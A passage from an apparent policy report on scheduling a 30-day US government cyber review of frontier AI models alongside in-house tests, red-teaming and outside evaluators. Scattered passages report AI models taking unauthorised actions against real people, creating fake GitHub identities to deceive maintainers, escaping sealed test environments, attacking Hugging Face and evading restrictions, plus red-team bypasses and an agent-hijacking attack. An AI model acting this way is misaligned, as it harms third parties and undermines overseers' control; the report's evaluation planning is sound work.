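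The merger record is a good reason to keep two schedules for an AI launch, one for an ordinary review and one for a review that officials extend. The wait is a month or less for nearly every deal and most of a year for a few, so the average delay from Second Requests, about six days across all 1,944 deals, is useless for planning.

AI reviews will probably run over more often than the 2.1% rate of Second Requests suggests, because the merger system covers many routine deals, whereas the AI order is aimed at the most capable models. Mergers worth more than $10 billion may be a better comparison. In fiscal 2025, 4 of 19 such mergers (21%) drew a Second Request, though that is a small sample.

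### Drug reviews: faster decisions that bunch before the deadline

Congress introduced deadlines for reviewing new drugs in 1992, in a law that also made drug companies pay fees to help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1997 it cut the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within those periods, but no law required it to.

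The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines don't account for all of the drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The 2001 average was still nearly twice the standard deadline. One likely reason is that the FDA can meet its deadline by sending an application back with objections, which leads to another round of review.

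In a paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 27 March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined how the deadlines affected the quality of the FDA's decisions. According to Harvard Magazine, they used the approval times of all "new molecular entities", or drugs with a new active ingredient, that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They looked at how the timing of approvals changed once there were deadlines, and then at what happened to the drugs on the market.

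Approvals had bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the deadlines sped up approval but that this bunching might have unintended consequences for safety. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had:

- 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8);
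- 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5);
- 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug (1.5 to 7.5).

The confidence intervals are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems. The true effect on withdrawals could be small or enormous.

FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the same journal, arguing that the agency's records did not support them. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that approvals just before a deadline were again linked to more safety problems. A 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had later safety events at about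 1.9 times the rate of the others.

The deadlines may not have caused these problems. Reviewers may finish easy cases early and need all the available time for drugs with doubtful evidence, which would be riskier under any schedule. But Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found in a 2021 *AER: Insights* paper that approvals also surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in those surges had more harmful side effects. The calendar has no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to assess, so hurried reviewing is a more convincing explanation for that pattern.

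An AI developer should therefore expect officials to report many of their findings near the end of the review period. If the launch is set for day 31, a serious finding on day 29 leaves almost no time to deal with it. Agreeing on an earlier date for preliminary results, such as day 15, would reduce that risk and give reviewers a reason to begin the difficult tests first.

### Where the comparison fails

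The older review periods are based on statutes, regulations or public commitments with published procedures. Exporters can look up which products need a classification request. Merging companies can look up which deals they must report and the penalty for closing early, which in 2025 was up to $53,088 a day. The merger agencies also report every year how often they used their powers, so a company can estimate its chances of a long review. The AI review period is based on an executive order and an unpublished framework, so developers can't look up which models need review, any penalty for releasing early, or how often reviews run long.

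An AI model can also change much more during review than a drug's active ingredient can. A developer can retrain it or replace its safeguards within days, so officials may finish testing a version that the company no longer intends to sell. Under export rules, a company that changes only the length of a product's encryption key has to report the change but doesn't need a new classification, according to BIS. An equivalent rule for AI would be difficult to write, because a small amount of extra training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that neither the developer nor the reviewers expect.

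A month's delay also matters more to an AI company than to a drug company. A drug that sells for 10 years loses less than 1% of that time to a 30-day delay, while rivals may overtake a leading AI model within a few months. Drug companies have adapted to reviews that last many months, but that is weak evidence that AI developers could do the same.

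## Preparing a model for review

A developer can do most of the work of preparing a model for review before the 30 days begin. The order limits how long officials have access, so a developer still arranging contracts and logins on day 5 has used up a sixth of the window with nothing tested. Developers have little public guidance on how to prepare. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that some people from the industry felt they were told little at the August briefing about how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework would keep changing with the technology. A developer should therefore check the reported terms with officials before each submission.

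### Asking whether the model is covered

Because the threshold is classified, a developer must ask officials whether its model is covered. People close to the policy have described the scheme's scope in conflicting ways. David Sacks said it applies only to a real step up in cyber capability. But in September a senior official said US review before foreign partners get a model "has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

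The official was defending a request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The administration has since dropped it, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal concerns Britain's access and doesn't suggest that American officials want to see fewer models. Sacks had already left his White House post when he described the narrower scope, so a developer planning a flagship launch should assume the broader one.

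The framework reportedly excludes open models, but The Daily Signal reports that officials are considering adding them. Some companies that work with open models don't know whether they could submit one for review, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Law firms advise developers to start with their own assessment. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* recommends evaluating early whether a model might be covered, and Levi and colleagues recommend internal tests of cyber capabilities. The most useful test is probably to compare the new model with the company's previous one, using the same tasks, tools and time limits. If the new model completes attacks that the old one could not, the company should expect it to be covered.

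If a company asks officials at the end of pretraining whether its model needs review, it has plenty of time to plan, but the answer can only be provisional because later training may make the model much better at hacking. Asking near release gets a firmer answer, but it may come too late. Suppose a company has 35 days of other work left when its near-final version is ready. If it waits 10 days for the answer before submitting that version, a 30-day review ends on day 40 and the launch is five days late.

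It is better for a company to ask twice whether its model is covered, first with an early forecast of the model's abilities and again with test results for the near-final version. In the meantime, it should prepare as if the model were covered. Some of that work will be wasted if the model isn't, but a company that wrongly assumes it doesn't need a review could have to delay its launch by the whole review period.

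Reportedly, no single office runs the review, so it isn't obvious whom to ask. CAISSI has no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer with a CAISSI testing agreement can start there, but it should ask for a written answer that states the NSA's decision and the model version it covers.

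### Which version to submit

Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting an earlier version lets the review window open sooner, but the results may not apply to the model that customers get.

| Version | When the window can open | What the results show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Months before release | Roughly what the finished model may do | The finished model is much more capable |
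| Near-final, with main training complete and safeguards still changing | Weeks before release | What the released model can do, if little changes | Late changes require a retest |
| Release candidate | After the freeze | How the actual product behaves | Too few days remain before release |

The near-final version is usually the best one to submit for review. Suppose a company has one ready 35 days before its planned release but won't freeze the release candidate until 14 days before. If it waits for the release candidate, a 30-day review delays the launch by 16 days. If it submits the near-final version, the review ends five days before the planned release. If officials also need seven days to retest the release candidate, they can start when the company freezes it and finish a week before launch.

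This works only if the developer freezes the release candidate on time. A change made three days before launch that needs a seven-day retest delays the launch by four days. The developer should also ask officials whether a model with unfinished safeguards is close enough to release for their review. Axios' sources contrasted near-release models with early-stage ones, and a near-final version is somewhere between the two.

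### Which changes should trigger a retest

There is no public rule on which changes to a model require officials to retest it. The company and officials should agree on one before the review begins, because once officials find a problem, both sides will have reasons to dispute what counts as a significant change. Even a little extra training can matter, so the following rule is based on what a change could affect rather than its size.

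| Change after submission | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training | The company's cyber tests; officials retest if the results cross an agreed limit |
| New tools, or more time and computing power per task | Officials' tests of the capabilities affected |
| Looser filters, or access for a wider group of users | Officials' tests of the safeguards |
| Stricter filters only | A short check that the other safeguards still work |
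| Price, branding or page design | Nothing |

New tools are easy to overlook because they don't change the model itself. But a model that can run code for 10 hours may complete attacks that it couldn't complete in one hour, so officials who tested it with the shorter limit would have underestimated its abilities.

The limit for further training has to allow for chance differences in test scores. Suppose the submitted version solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks. A second run of the same version could easily solve 10 more or fewer by chance. If the company runs each version five times and compares the averages, chance will rarely account for a difference of 10 tasks. A reasonable limit would therefore be an average rise of more than 10 tasks, or repeated success at a kind of attack that the submitted version never completed. The company has an interest in finding no change, so officials should choose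 some of the tasks.

### How officials reach the model

The order calls for "access" without specifying its form. The simplest form is an interface like the one customers use, through which officials send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The weights stay with the company, and its engineers can quickly replace one version with another. But the company's servers would have to process every test question, so officials would presumably use this kind of interface only for unclassified tests.

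If officials run the model on government machines, they can keep their questions secret, but the developer has to give them a copy of the weights. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The developer would also have to securely transfer each revised version. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, which CAISI probably can't buy on its budget of $10 million a year, though the NSA may have its own.

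A third possibility is for officials to work on isolated machines at the developer's premises. The weights stay on site, and the developer agrees not to watch the tests. This seems the best compromise, but officials would have to approve the site for classified work, so the developer needs to propose it much earlier than it would the other arrangements. If officials refuse, the developer could offer the interface for testing safeguards and limit government machines to the classified benchmark.

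Officials should test the model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without them show what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, while tests with them show what an ordinary customer could do. The government's intervention against Fable 5 began with a report that its safeguards had failed, so a review limited to the underlying model would have missed that failure. If the safeguards aren't ready on the first day, officials can start with the unprotected model and test the protected version once the company has frozen its filters.

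Testing a model without safeguards can be dangerous if it can reach the internet. Nolan reports that UK AISI switched off key cyber filters and deliberately gave two models internet access during evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintain software there. Before handing over a model, a developer should find out how officials will isolate it and who can shut it down.

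### Handling conditions, and whose employees they restrict

The reported conditions for the review period come from one Axios story based on anonymous sources. Officials or companies would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. The story also says that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but does not specify whose employees.

Later coverage doesn't settle the question. The Blaze says that the limits apply to AI companies' employees, but its only source is Axios. Nolan also relies on Axios and says only that the wording "seems to suggest" limits on the company's staff. She notes that companies' internal use of unreleased models had become a concern after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That concern would give officials a motive for such limits.

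The text of the order gives some support to the other reading. It makes the government's access subject to "insider-risk" protections, along with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. "Insider" here most naturally means a government employee or contractor who might misuse or leak a developer's model. But the framework could depart from the order, as it reportedly does on open models, so it could still include limits on company staff.

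Even if the limits apply to company staff, they might not stop all testing. "Limited" could mean that only people on an approved list may use the model. It could also refer only to the copy that officials are testing, which would leave engineers free to use another. Google's Argon release is weak evidence against a complete ban, because outside security experts may have used the model during the official review, and it would be strange to allow them but keep out Google's own testers.

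A developer that can't get a clear answer should prepare two schedules:

- If the limits apply only to government staff or to the submitted copy, the company's own tests can run during the review.
- If the limits bar the company's staff from every copy, its tests have to stop until the review ends. With 35 days of work that all needs the model, the launch would be 30 days late even if the review opened on the first of those days.

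Under an approved list, the developer could use the first schedule if the list covered everyone it needed, including outside red-teamers. The developer should give officials the names before the window opens and ask for written confirmation that these people can continue working.

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published more detail about security in a separate document, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. The advice is aimed particularly at unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The document isn't part of the review framework, but the NSA and CISA had major roles in designing it, so the practices are a reasonable guide to what officials would consider secure.

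The document recommends giving agents only the access they need, restricting network connections to an approved list, and routing them through a monitored gateway. Its particular focus is on routes through which someone could copy the weights. Operators should also plant canaries, decoys that alert them when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Companies should test these controls before relying on them, and senior leaders should be satisfied that the risks are acceptable before an evaluation starts.

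### Documents and people

The company should agree on confidentiality terms before it shares anything sensitive, including its early forecast of a model's capabilities. The order promises several kinds of protection but leaves the specifics for weights and trade secrets to be worked out later, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* points out. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to insist on both legal and technical assurances, because information could be exposed through public-records requests or espionage.

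Public records requests are a realistic concern. An AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation has already filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, according to The Daily Signal. That request doesn't cover any company's data, but others might. A developer should clearly mark trade secrets in its submissions and ask officials to warn it before releasing any of its documents.

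Officials may ask for more than access to the model. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies taking part could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The company should decide in advance which of these questions it will answer and who can approve the answers. Otherwise its lawyers may use up days of the review period on each question.

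The company will also need people with security clearances, which can take months to obtain. If none of its safety engineers has one, officials may be able to tell the company that the model failed a classified test but not how. Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider clearances as part of their preparation. It would be sensible to have at least two cleared engineers, so that repairs can continue when one is away.

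When the company reports its own cyber results, it should give the exact model version, the tools the model had, the time allowed for each task and whether the safeguards were on. Without those details, officials who get a different result can't tell whether the model or the test changed. The company should separately describe what each safeguard blocks, who will get a less restricted version and what it will do if someone bypasses the safeguards.

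Finally, the file should give the planned date of release to trusted partners, since the order counts the review period back from that date. Sacks said that lawyers who draft executive orders had told him the 30 days were calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That leaves about 21 working days, or fewer if there are public holidays.

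### What to have ready before the first day

| Item | Ready when | Premature if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Officials have answered in writing, or the company has decided to proceed as if covered | The only answer concerns a much weaker version |
| Version | Main training is complete and both sides have a digital fingerprint of the files | Cyber scores are still rising with each new version |
| Later changes | Both sides have accepted a retest rule and a freeze date | The company plans another long training run |
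| Access | Officials have logged in and completed a trial task | Engineers are still installing the model |
| Safeguards | Officials can test with them off, and have a date for testing with them on | Nobody has decided which protections customers will get |
| Isolation | The company or officials have tested the network limits, logs and shutdown | The model could reach outside systems unnoticed |
| Employees | Officials have explained the limits, or the company has prepared both schedules | A ban on staff access would stop essential tests and the launch date allows no time for them |
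| Documents and contacts | Confidentiality terms are signed and cleared staff are available | The company can't reproduce its own test results |
| Release date | Trusted partners have a planned date that leaves room for the full review | The date depends on training that hasn't finished |

Rising cyber scores are the most serious warning sign. A missing document may delay the review by a day or two, but if the model is still getting better at hacking, officials may have to repeat their main tests on a later version. The order doesn't say whether repeating them would start a new 30-day period, so the company should ask before submitting a model it expects to replace.

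## Running government review at the same time as safety tests and red-teaming

Most of a developer's safety tests can run while officials review the model, so a 30-day review doesn't have to delay the launch. But some tests need finished safeguards, and the same engineers often have to support several groups of testers at once. A developer therefore needs one calendar that covers officials, outside testers and its own staff.

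### What developers test, and how long it takes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 illustrates the work done before a launch. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It tests several saved versions (snapshots) of a model during training, and assesses the most serious risks using the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. In-house capability testing therefore has no clear start, and only the last part of it can overlap with a review of a near-final model.

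Anthropic reported results on five benchmarks of cyber capabilities. In one, ExploitBench, the model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and a single attempt can last up to 12 hours. Anthropic switches off its safeguards for these tests, so they can begin before the safeguards are ready.

Alignment tests check whether a model misleads users, evades oversight or acts outside its instructions. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 included automated audits, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring of its use by staff in their ordinary work. The monitoring found the model trying to get around restrictions or reach a service improperly in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. If the true rate were one in 10,000, staff would need to generate about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A rule that barred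 employees from using the model during review would prevent this kind of test.

Outside red-teamers can work much faster. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours attacking Opus 5's cyber safeguards and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Hours of effort are a poor guide to the number of days to reserve, because 100 hours of work would take one full-time tester two and a half weeks but five testers two and a half days.

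*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the best collection of figures for government and independent evaluators. An AI model compiled the figures and miclchen only spot-checked them, so planners should confirm any they rely on. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological threats.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model |
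|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figure for GPT-5 is the best supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also puts the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator at between two and three weeks.

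CAISI and UK AISI don't appear to publish such figures, so these entries are the best guide to how long American testers had before the executive order. The order's 30 days are more than four times the week CAISI had with each Claude model. The comparison is rough, though, because Anthropic lists CAISI's red-teaming of Opus 4.6 under biological risks, while the new review is mainly about hacking.

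An evaluator with only a short period of access may have nothing useful to report. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the most serious risks, according to miclchen. That is about four weeks, nearly the same length as the American window. A company that gave independent evaluators this long could usually run the government review at the same time.

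Smaller upgrades may leave less time to run government review alongside other tests. Anthropic sometimes omits its most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, when a model doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities. Even the most capable models don't always get full outside testing. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks.

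### Which tests can overlap with the review

The lengths below come from the published cases above where available. The others are planning assumptions, which the calendar later in this section also uses.

| Test | Length | What it needs first | Overlap with cyber review? | What the developer can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house capability tests | 10 days after the freeze (assumed) | A stable snapshot | Yes, on a separate copy | Scores and full test conditions |
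| Alignment tests | 14 days (assumed) | Main training complete, and staff using the model | Yes, if staff keep access | A summary, plus any serious incident |
| Outside red-teaming | 16 to 100 hours per firm for Opus 5 | Near-final safeguards | Yes | Successful attacks, privately until repaired |
| UK AISI tests | 3 working days to 8 days | A snapshot and an agreed scope | Yes, if US officials don't object | Findings that UK AISI agrees to release |
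| Independent evaluations | 8 days to 3 weeks | A snapshot and time to build tests | Yes | Whatever the evaluator's contract allows |
| Retests after repairs | 6 days (assumed) | Repaired safeguards | Yes | A list of old attacks and whether they still work |
| Release decision | 1 day (assumed) | All the results | No | The decision and the reasons for it |

Officials may not be able to share much in return, since the government's cyber benchmark is classified. They may also want to hide their test prompts from the developer. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google can't see an outside evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind researchers expect this protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. A developer that offered something similar could let officials do more of their testing on its servers.

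### What has to stay in order

A company has to know roughly how well a model can hack before deciding how strict its safeguards should be. Anthropic gave Opus 5 cyber safeguards similar to Fable 5's because its tests showed Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and sometimes close to Mythos 5. A company therefore needs early capability results before it sets the safeguards, and it needs the safeguards in place before testers try to break them.

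Safeguard tests need near-final safeguards, but they may not need the final model. Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards on an earlier snapshot and said they generally work the same way across snapshots. That claim is less convincing for the first stage of its cyber protection, a probe that reads the model's internal activity and flags items for a separate AI classifier to examine. Further training changes that activity and could make the probe less accurate, so it would be sensible to repeat a few attacks on the release candidate.

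After a fix, testers should check that the old attack fails and that the fix hasn't made new attacks possible. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier test periods and starting new rounds of automated red-teaming. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at an institute for AI evaluation, describes the usual pattern as testing, fixing and more testing before the developer decides whether to release. The schedule therefore needs time for at least a second round of red-teaming.

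Some flaws appear only in the complete product. In 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked. Its testers then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. By combining these with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, they could take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Officials who have examined only the model alone may reasonably want to test the finished product later, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment after deployment.

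The release decision should wait for all the results, because good tests of the same model can disagree and one result alone can mislead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 built a working attack on an old version of the Firefox browser in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. UK AISI tested the two models on simulated company networks and found them about equally capable. On one of those networks, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. These findings can both be right, since breaking into a browser and moving through a badly protected network take different skills.

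Companies don't have to wait for the government's results, but one that launched a day before officials reported a serious flaw would risk the kind of intervention that took Fable 5 off the market.

### Engineers, computing power and test environments

Two tests that run at the same time can slow each other down if they need the same staff. Suppose a company's in-house cyber tests take six engineers 10 days, or 60 engineer-days of work. If two of the six are answering officials' questions instead, the other four need 15 days. If outside red-teaming can't start until the cyber tests end, the launch is five days late. The review has caused that delay even if it ends well before the launch. Moving two engineers from other work would prevent the delay, but only if they already knew the tests.

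Computing power is easier to plan. ExploitBench requires five attempts at each of 41 flaws in two set-ups, or 410 attempts. At the limit of 12 hours each, they take up to 4,920 hours. ExploitGym, another of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks, has 869 tasks and a six-hour limit in its longer version, so one attempt at each takes up to 5,214 hours. A company with 100 isolated test environments could finish both in just over four days. If officials used half of them, the same work would take more than eight days.

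Running the model for these tests also takes processors. UK AISI allowed Opus 5 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on its simulated networks, so ten attempts could use a billion. OpenAI spent 700,000 processor-hours on automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running about 2,100 processors continuously for two weeks. A developer should find out how much capacity officials expect before it promises the same processors to its own red-teamers.

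Secure environments are probably the hardest resource to add at short notice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments. After incidents like that, a developer can't safely clear a backlog by adding a few spare servers. If it has only one suitable environment and officials reserve it until day 23, the company's own hacking tests have to wait, even though its staff are free to use the model.

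### A worked calendar

Suppose a company freezes its release candidate on day 0 and expects to finish its own work on day 30, when it plans to release the model to trusted partners. It submits a near-final version for review a week before the freeze.

| Task | Days | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Government cyber review | −7 to 23 | Near-final version |
| In-house capability tests and final safeguard settings | 0 to 10 | Release candidate |
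| Alignment tests, including use by staff | 0 to 14 | Release candidate |
| UK AISI tests | 0 to 8 | Release candidate |
| Independent evaluation | 0 to 21 | Release candidate |
| Outside red-teaming | 10 to 24 | Final safeguard settings |
| Small repairs and retests | 24 to 30 | Red-teamers' findings |
| Release decision | 30 | All results |

The capability tests, outside red-teaming and retests form the critical path, so an extra day on any of them delays the launch by a day. The review ends on day 23, so it has seven days of slack. Officials have the near-final version for a week and can switch to the release candidate for the remaining 23 days. They can also test the final safeguards from day 10 to day 23.

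The next table uses the same 30 days of company work but changes when the review opens or whether staff can use the model.

| Plan | Review | Company's work ends | Launch | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a week before the freeze | −7 to 23 | Day 30 | Day 30 | None, with 7 days of slack |
| Open on the day of the freeze | 0 to 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | None, with no slack |
| Open after outside red-teaming | 24 to 54 | Day 30 | Day 54 | 24 days |
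| Open a week before the freeze, but bar staff from the model | −7 to 23 | Day 53 | Day 53 | 23 days |

Starting government review after red-teaming ends adds 24 days to the schedule. Officials then get a model that other people have already examined, but the company could get much of the same benefit by sending officials the red-teamers' findings during the review.

A ban on staff access delays the launch almost as much, even though the review opens early. The company can't start its 30 days of work until day 23, so it finishes on day 53. This assumes that engineers can still use the model during the last week before the freeze. If the ban also stops that work, they have 37 days of work left on day 23, and the launch moves to day 60. Until officials explain whom the reported limits cover, the company should plan for days 53 and 60 as well as day 30.

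The company also needs officials to agree to the early start. Starting the review on day −7 would give them the model 37 days before the planned release, a week earlier than the order provides for. If they insist on the last 30 days before release, the review runs from day 0 to day 30. That adds no delay if the review finishes on time, but finishing even one day late would postpone the launch.

For a smaller upgrade that needs only 20 days of company work after the freeze, a review from day −7 to day 23 adds three days. The company could avoid this delay by starting the review on day −10, if the model is close enough to its final form by then.

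### Coordinating with UK AISI and independent evaluators

The calendar assumes that American and British officials can test at the same time. In 2026, the US government briefly asked to test first, then dropped the request. If officials revived it, UK AISI would have to wait until day 23, and an eight-day test would end on day 31, one day late. A three-week independent evaluation that also had to wait until day 23 would end on day 44 and delay the launch by two weeks. The company should therefore ask officials before the review opens whether other evaluators may use the model during it.

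Another option is to give outside testers an earlier version. UK AISI tested early snapshots of Opus 5 for hacking ability, and Anthropic printed AISI's findings word for word in the system card. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions and then the final release candidate. Giving testers both versions is better if there is time, because they can build and correct their tests on the early version and use their time with the release candidate for measurement.

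Testers should know exactly which version they have. If UK AISI tests a snapshot from day −20 and American officials test the release candidate, their results could differ because of the version, the tests or both. Giving them the same snapshot would allow a fair comparison, even if each also tests another version.

A developer can divide the work among testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card lists UK AISI's testing of cyber safeguards alongside outside red-teaming campaigns. A developer could ask UK AISI to focus on safeguards while American officials run their classified capability test. Some duplication is still useful, as the different results for Opus 5 show.

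Results also need to arrive a few days before launch. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had preliminary findings on 14 November and published its report on 19 November. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its report on Claude Opus 5.5 as dated 22 September 2026, the model's launch date. Outside evaluators can evidently publish on launch day, but a company that first sees the results that morning can't act on them before release.

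### Embedded evaluators: what is in place

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could follow a model throughout training and investigate problems as they appeared, without waiting for the company to submit a near-final version.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified,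 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

METR was the only evaluator with that much access when Anthropic announced it. UA.News describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can still publish freely, while those at the bottom, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

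Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the details of Faculty's access were still unsettled. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies shouldn't choose embedded evaluators with which they do other significant business, and METR is a more convincing choice by that standard.

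OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details below come mainly from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Stated length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | None reported |
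| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None reported |

In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen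 these relationships over time.

Restrictions like these limit what evaluators can find out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. More time would have helped, as would the familiarity with a company's systems that evaluators gain from months of working there.

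The main advantage of embedded evaluators over a fixed government window is that they already know the model and its test tools. Officials may spend the first days of a 30-day review learning to use them. An embedded team can raise a concern months before the freeze, when a repair is least likely to delay the launch. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to check companies' claims about loss of control. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, but its trouble with Opus 4.6 gives the argument some support.

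An advantage of a fixed window is that everyone knows when officials should finish, whereas an embedded team may report a serious concern two days before launch or six weeks after it. If OpenAI keeps releasing flagship models about 66 days apart, Apollo's four months there will probably include one or two of those launches. None of the published terms requires a launch to wait for an embedded evaluator's approval.

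For now, embedded evaluators can't replace the government's review. OpenAI's four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, while the government wants to measure hacking ability with classified tests. METR's wider role at Anthropic doesn't give its staff access to those tests either. Evaluators and officials can still help each other. For example, if METR has already checked how Anthropic monitors its models, officials could rely on that work and use their 30 days to test capabilities.

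If the government restricts who can use a model during review, it could shut out embedded evaluators along with employees, so the company should include the evaluators on any list of approved users. It should also expect them to be busy elsewhere at times. METR now has projects at both companies, and Reuters reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would force METR to keep separate teams.

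### Documents due at release

California and the European Union both require documents when a company releases a frontier model. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it. The EU's requirements come from its AI Act, and the code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply.

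The table follows these texts as the authorities originally adopted them, so a company's lawyers should check for amendments before each launch.

| Document | Required by | Who gets it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | SB 53 | The public | Before or at deployment of a new frontier model |
| Safety and security model report | EU code | The EU's AI Office | By release on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim report |
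| Technical documentation | AI Act | The AI Office, on request | Ready by release in the EU |
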